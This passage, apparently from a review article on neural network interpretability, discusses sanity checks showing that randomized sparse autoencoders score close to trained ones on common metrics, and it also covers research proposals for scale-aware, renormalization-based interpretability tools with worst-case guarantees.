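Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They first used artificial data, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them, so interference between features didn't make the task impossible.

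In the next experiment, the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6 percent. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were frequent. Reconstruction error is an average over inputs, so missing a rare feature increases it only slightly.

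For the tests on real activations, mainly from the model Gemma-2-2B, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Their headline comparisons were close:

| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
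| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from single latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They suggest that sparse autoencoders may train lazily, reducing the error by slightly adjusting random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

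The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting position allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore align a soft-frozen direction with a feature far better than chance, even though 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues used to count a feature as recovered.

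The fully frozen versions, a stricter test, explained only about 60 percent of the variance, and freezing the decoder lowered the score for changing facts from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But in one setting, a fully frozen decoder scored 0.70 at identifying concepts, the same as the trained one. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The case against using concept identification as a measure is therefore strong, but the evidence on reconstruction and causal editing is more mixed.

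*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real* (2025) proposes testing latents against "knockoffs", artificial variables that imitate the latents but add no information about the outcome beyond what the latents provide. Latents that predict the outcome no better than their knockoffs are probably false discoveries.

### The case for scale-aware tools

Sparse autoencoders provide no rule for when to stop splitting features and no bound on the effect of what they leave out. Lauren Greenspan, with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira at the research organization PIBBSS, proposed using renormalization for such problems in *Renormalization Roadmap*, a research agenda for the AI safety community. Greenspan, Vaintrob and ten colleagues developed the case further in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*.

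They distinguish what a network does from what an interpretability tool does. Training may lead a network to organize information by scale, which they call implicit renormalization. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, starting with the overall composition and ending with edges and textures. The noise level corresponds to scale. Explicit renormalization is a tool a researcher applies afterward, such as a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary size sets the resolution. They argue that the tool's resolution should match the finest scale at which the network has learned structured features.

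The main goal is to guarantee, roughly, that given a coarse description of the network's state, changes in the ignored details can't alter a chosen output by more than ε. The researcher still has to choose the output, because a detail that doesn't affect the grammar of an answer may determine whether it is true. Greenspan and colleagues think that a probabilistic guarantee is achievable and that a strict bound on every ignored component is desirable.

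The ignored details could be the kernel modes with small eigenvalues, as in the work of Howard and colleagues. But an eigenvalue measures average variation over the data, not how strongly the output responds. Suppose one feature is active in one input in 100,000 and another in one input in ten, and both change the activations by the same amount when active. The rare feature contributes about 10,000 times less variance, so a cutoff based on eigenvalues would probably remove it, even if it completely determines what the model does on those rare inputs, which may be the ones that matter most for AI safety.

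An adversary may also be able to exploit the details a method ignores, even if they have little effect on average. Even a critical ReLU network, which preserves the mean squared size of small changes, greatly stretches changes in a few directions. Greenspan and colleagues list "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink as one moves to coarser scales but still affect large-scale behavior, as one way such a method could fail.

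#### Proposals and tests so far

Greenspan and colleagues want to follow the path that led from *Toy Models of Superposition* to sparse autoencoders. They propose a small model that shows how features combine across scales, followed by a general tool for real networks. In February 2026 both were still plans. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows the right scales for a neural network, that criticality may apply only in restricted cases, and that the tool may need too much compute for the largest models.

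Some related methods work with individual networks instead of averages over an ensemble. One measures how parts of a small trained language model respond to slight changes in the data distribution. These responses are called susceptibilities, but they differ from the layer-to-layer factors χ_∥ and χ_⊥. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) looks for features in the kernel of a particular network. Both methods start from the actual weights, so the symmetry objection doesn't apply to them, but they also don't predict the features before training.

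*Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) treats the structure and training of a fully connected network as a renormalization of the input data, and concludes that the main features the network extracts are self-similar, meaning that they look alike at different scales. Researchers could look for this self-similarity in a trained network, but they would need to define scale for the data. For photographs, the distance between pixels is an obvious choice, but the pixel-scrambling argument implies that a fully connected network would have to learn those distances.

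Synthetic data with a known hierarchy would make such claims easier to test. Aryeh Brill, one of Greenspan's coauthors, released code in 2026 that generates such datasets. Researchers can train a network on them, apply a proposed coarse-graining and check whether it recovers the known levels.
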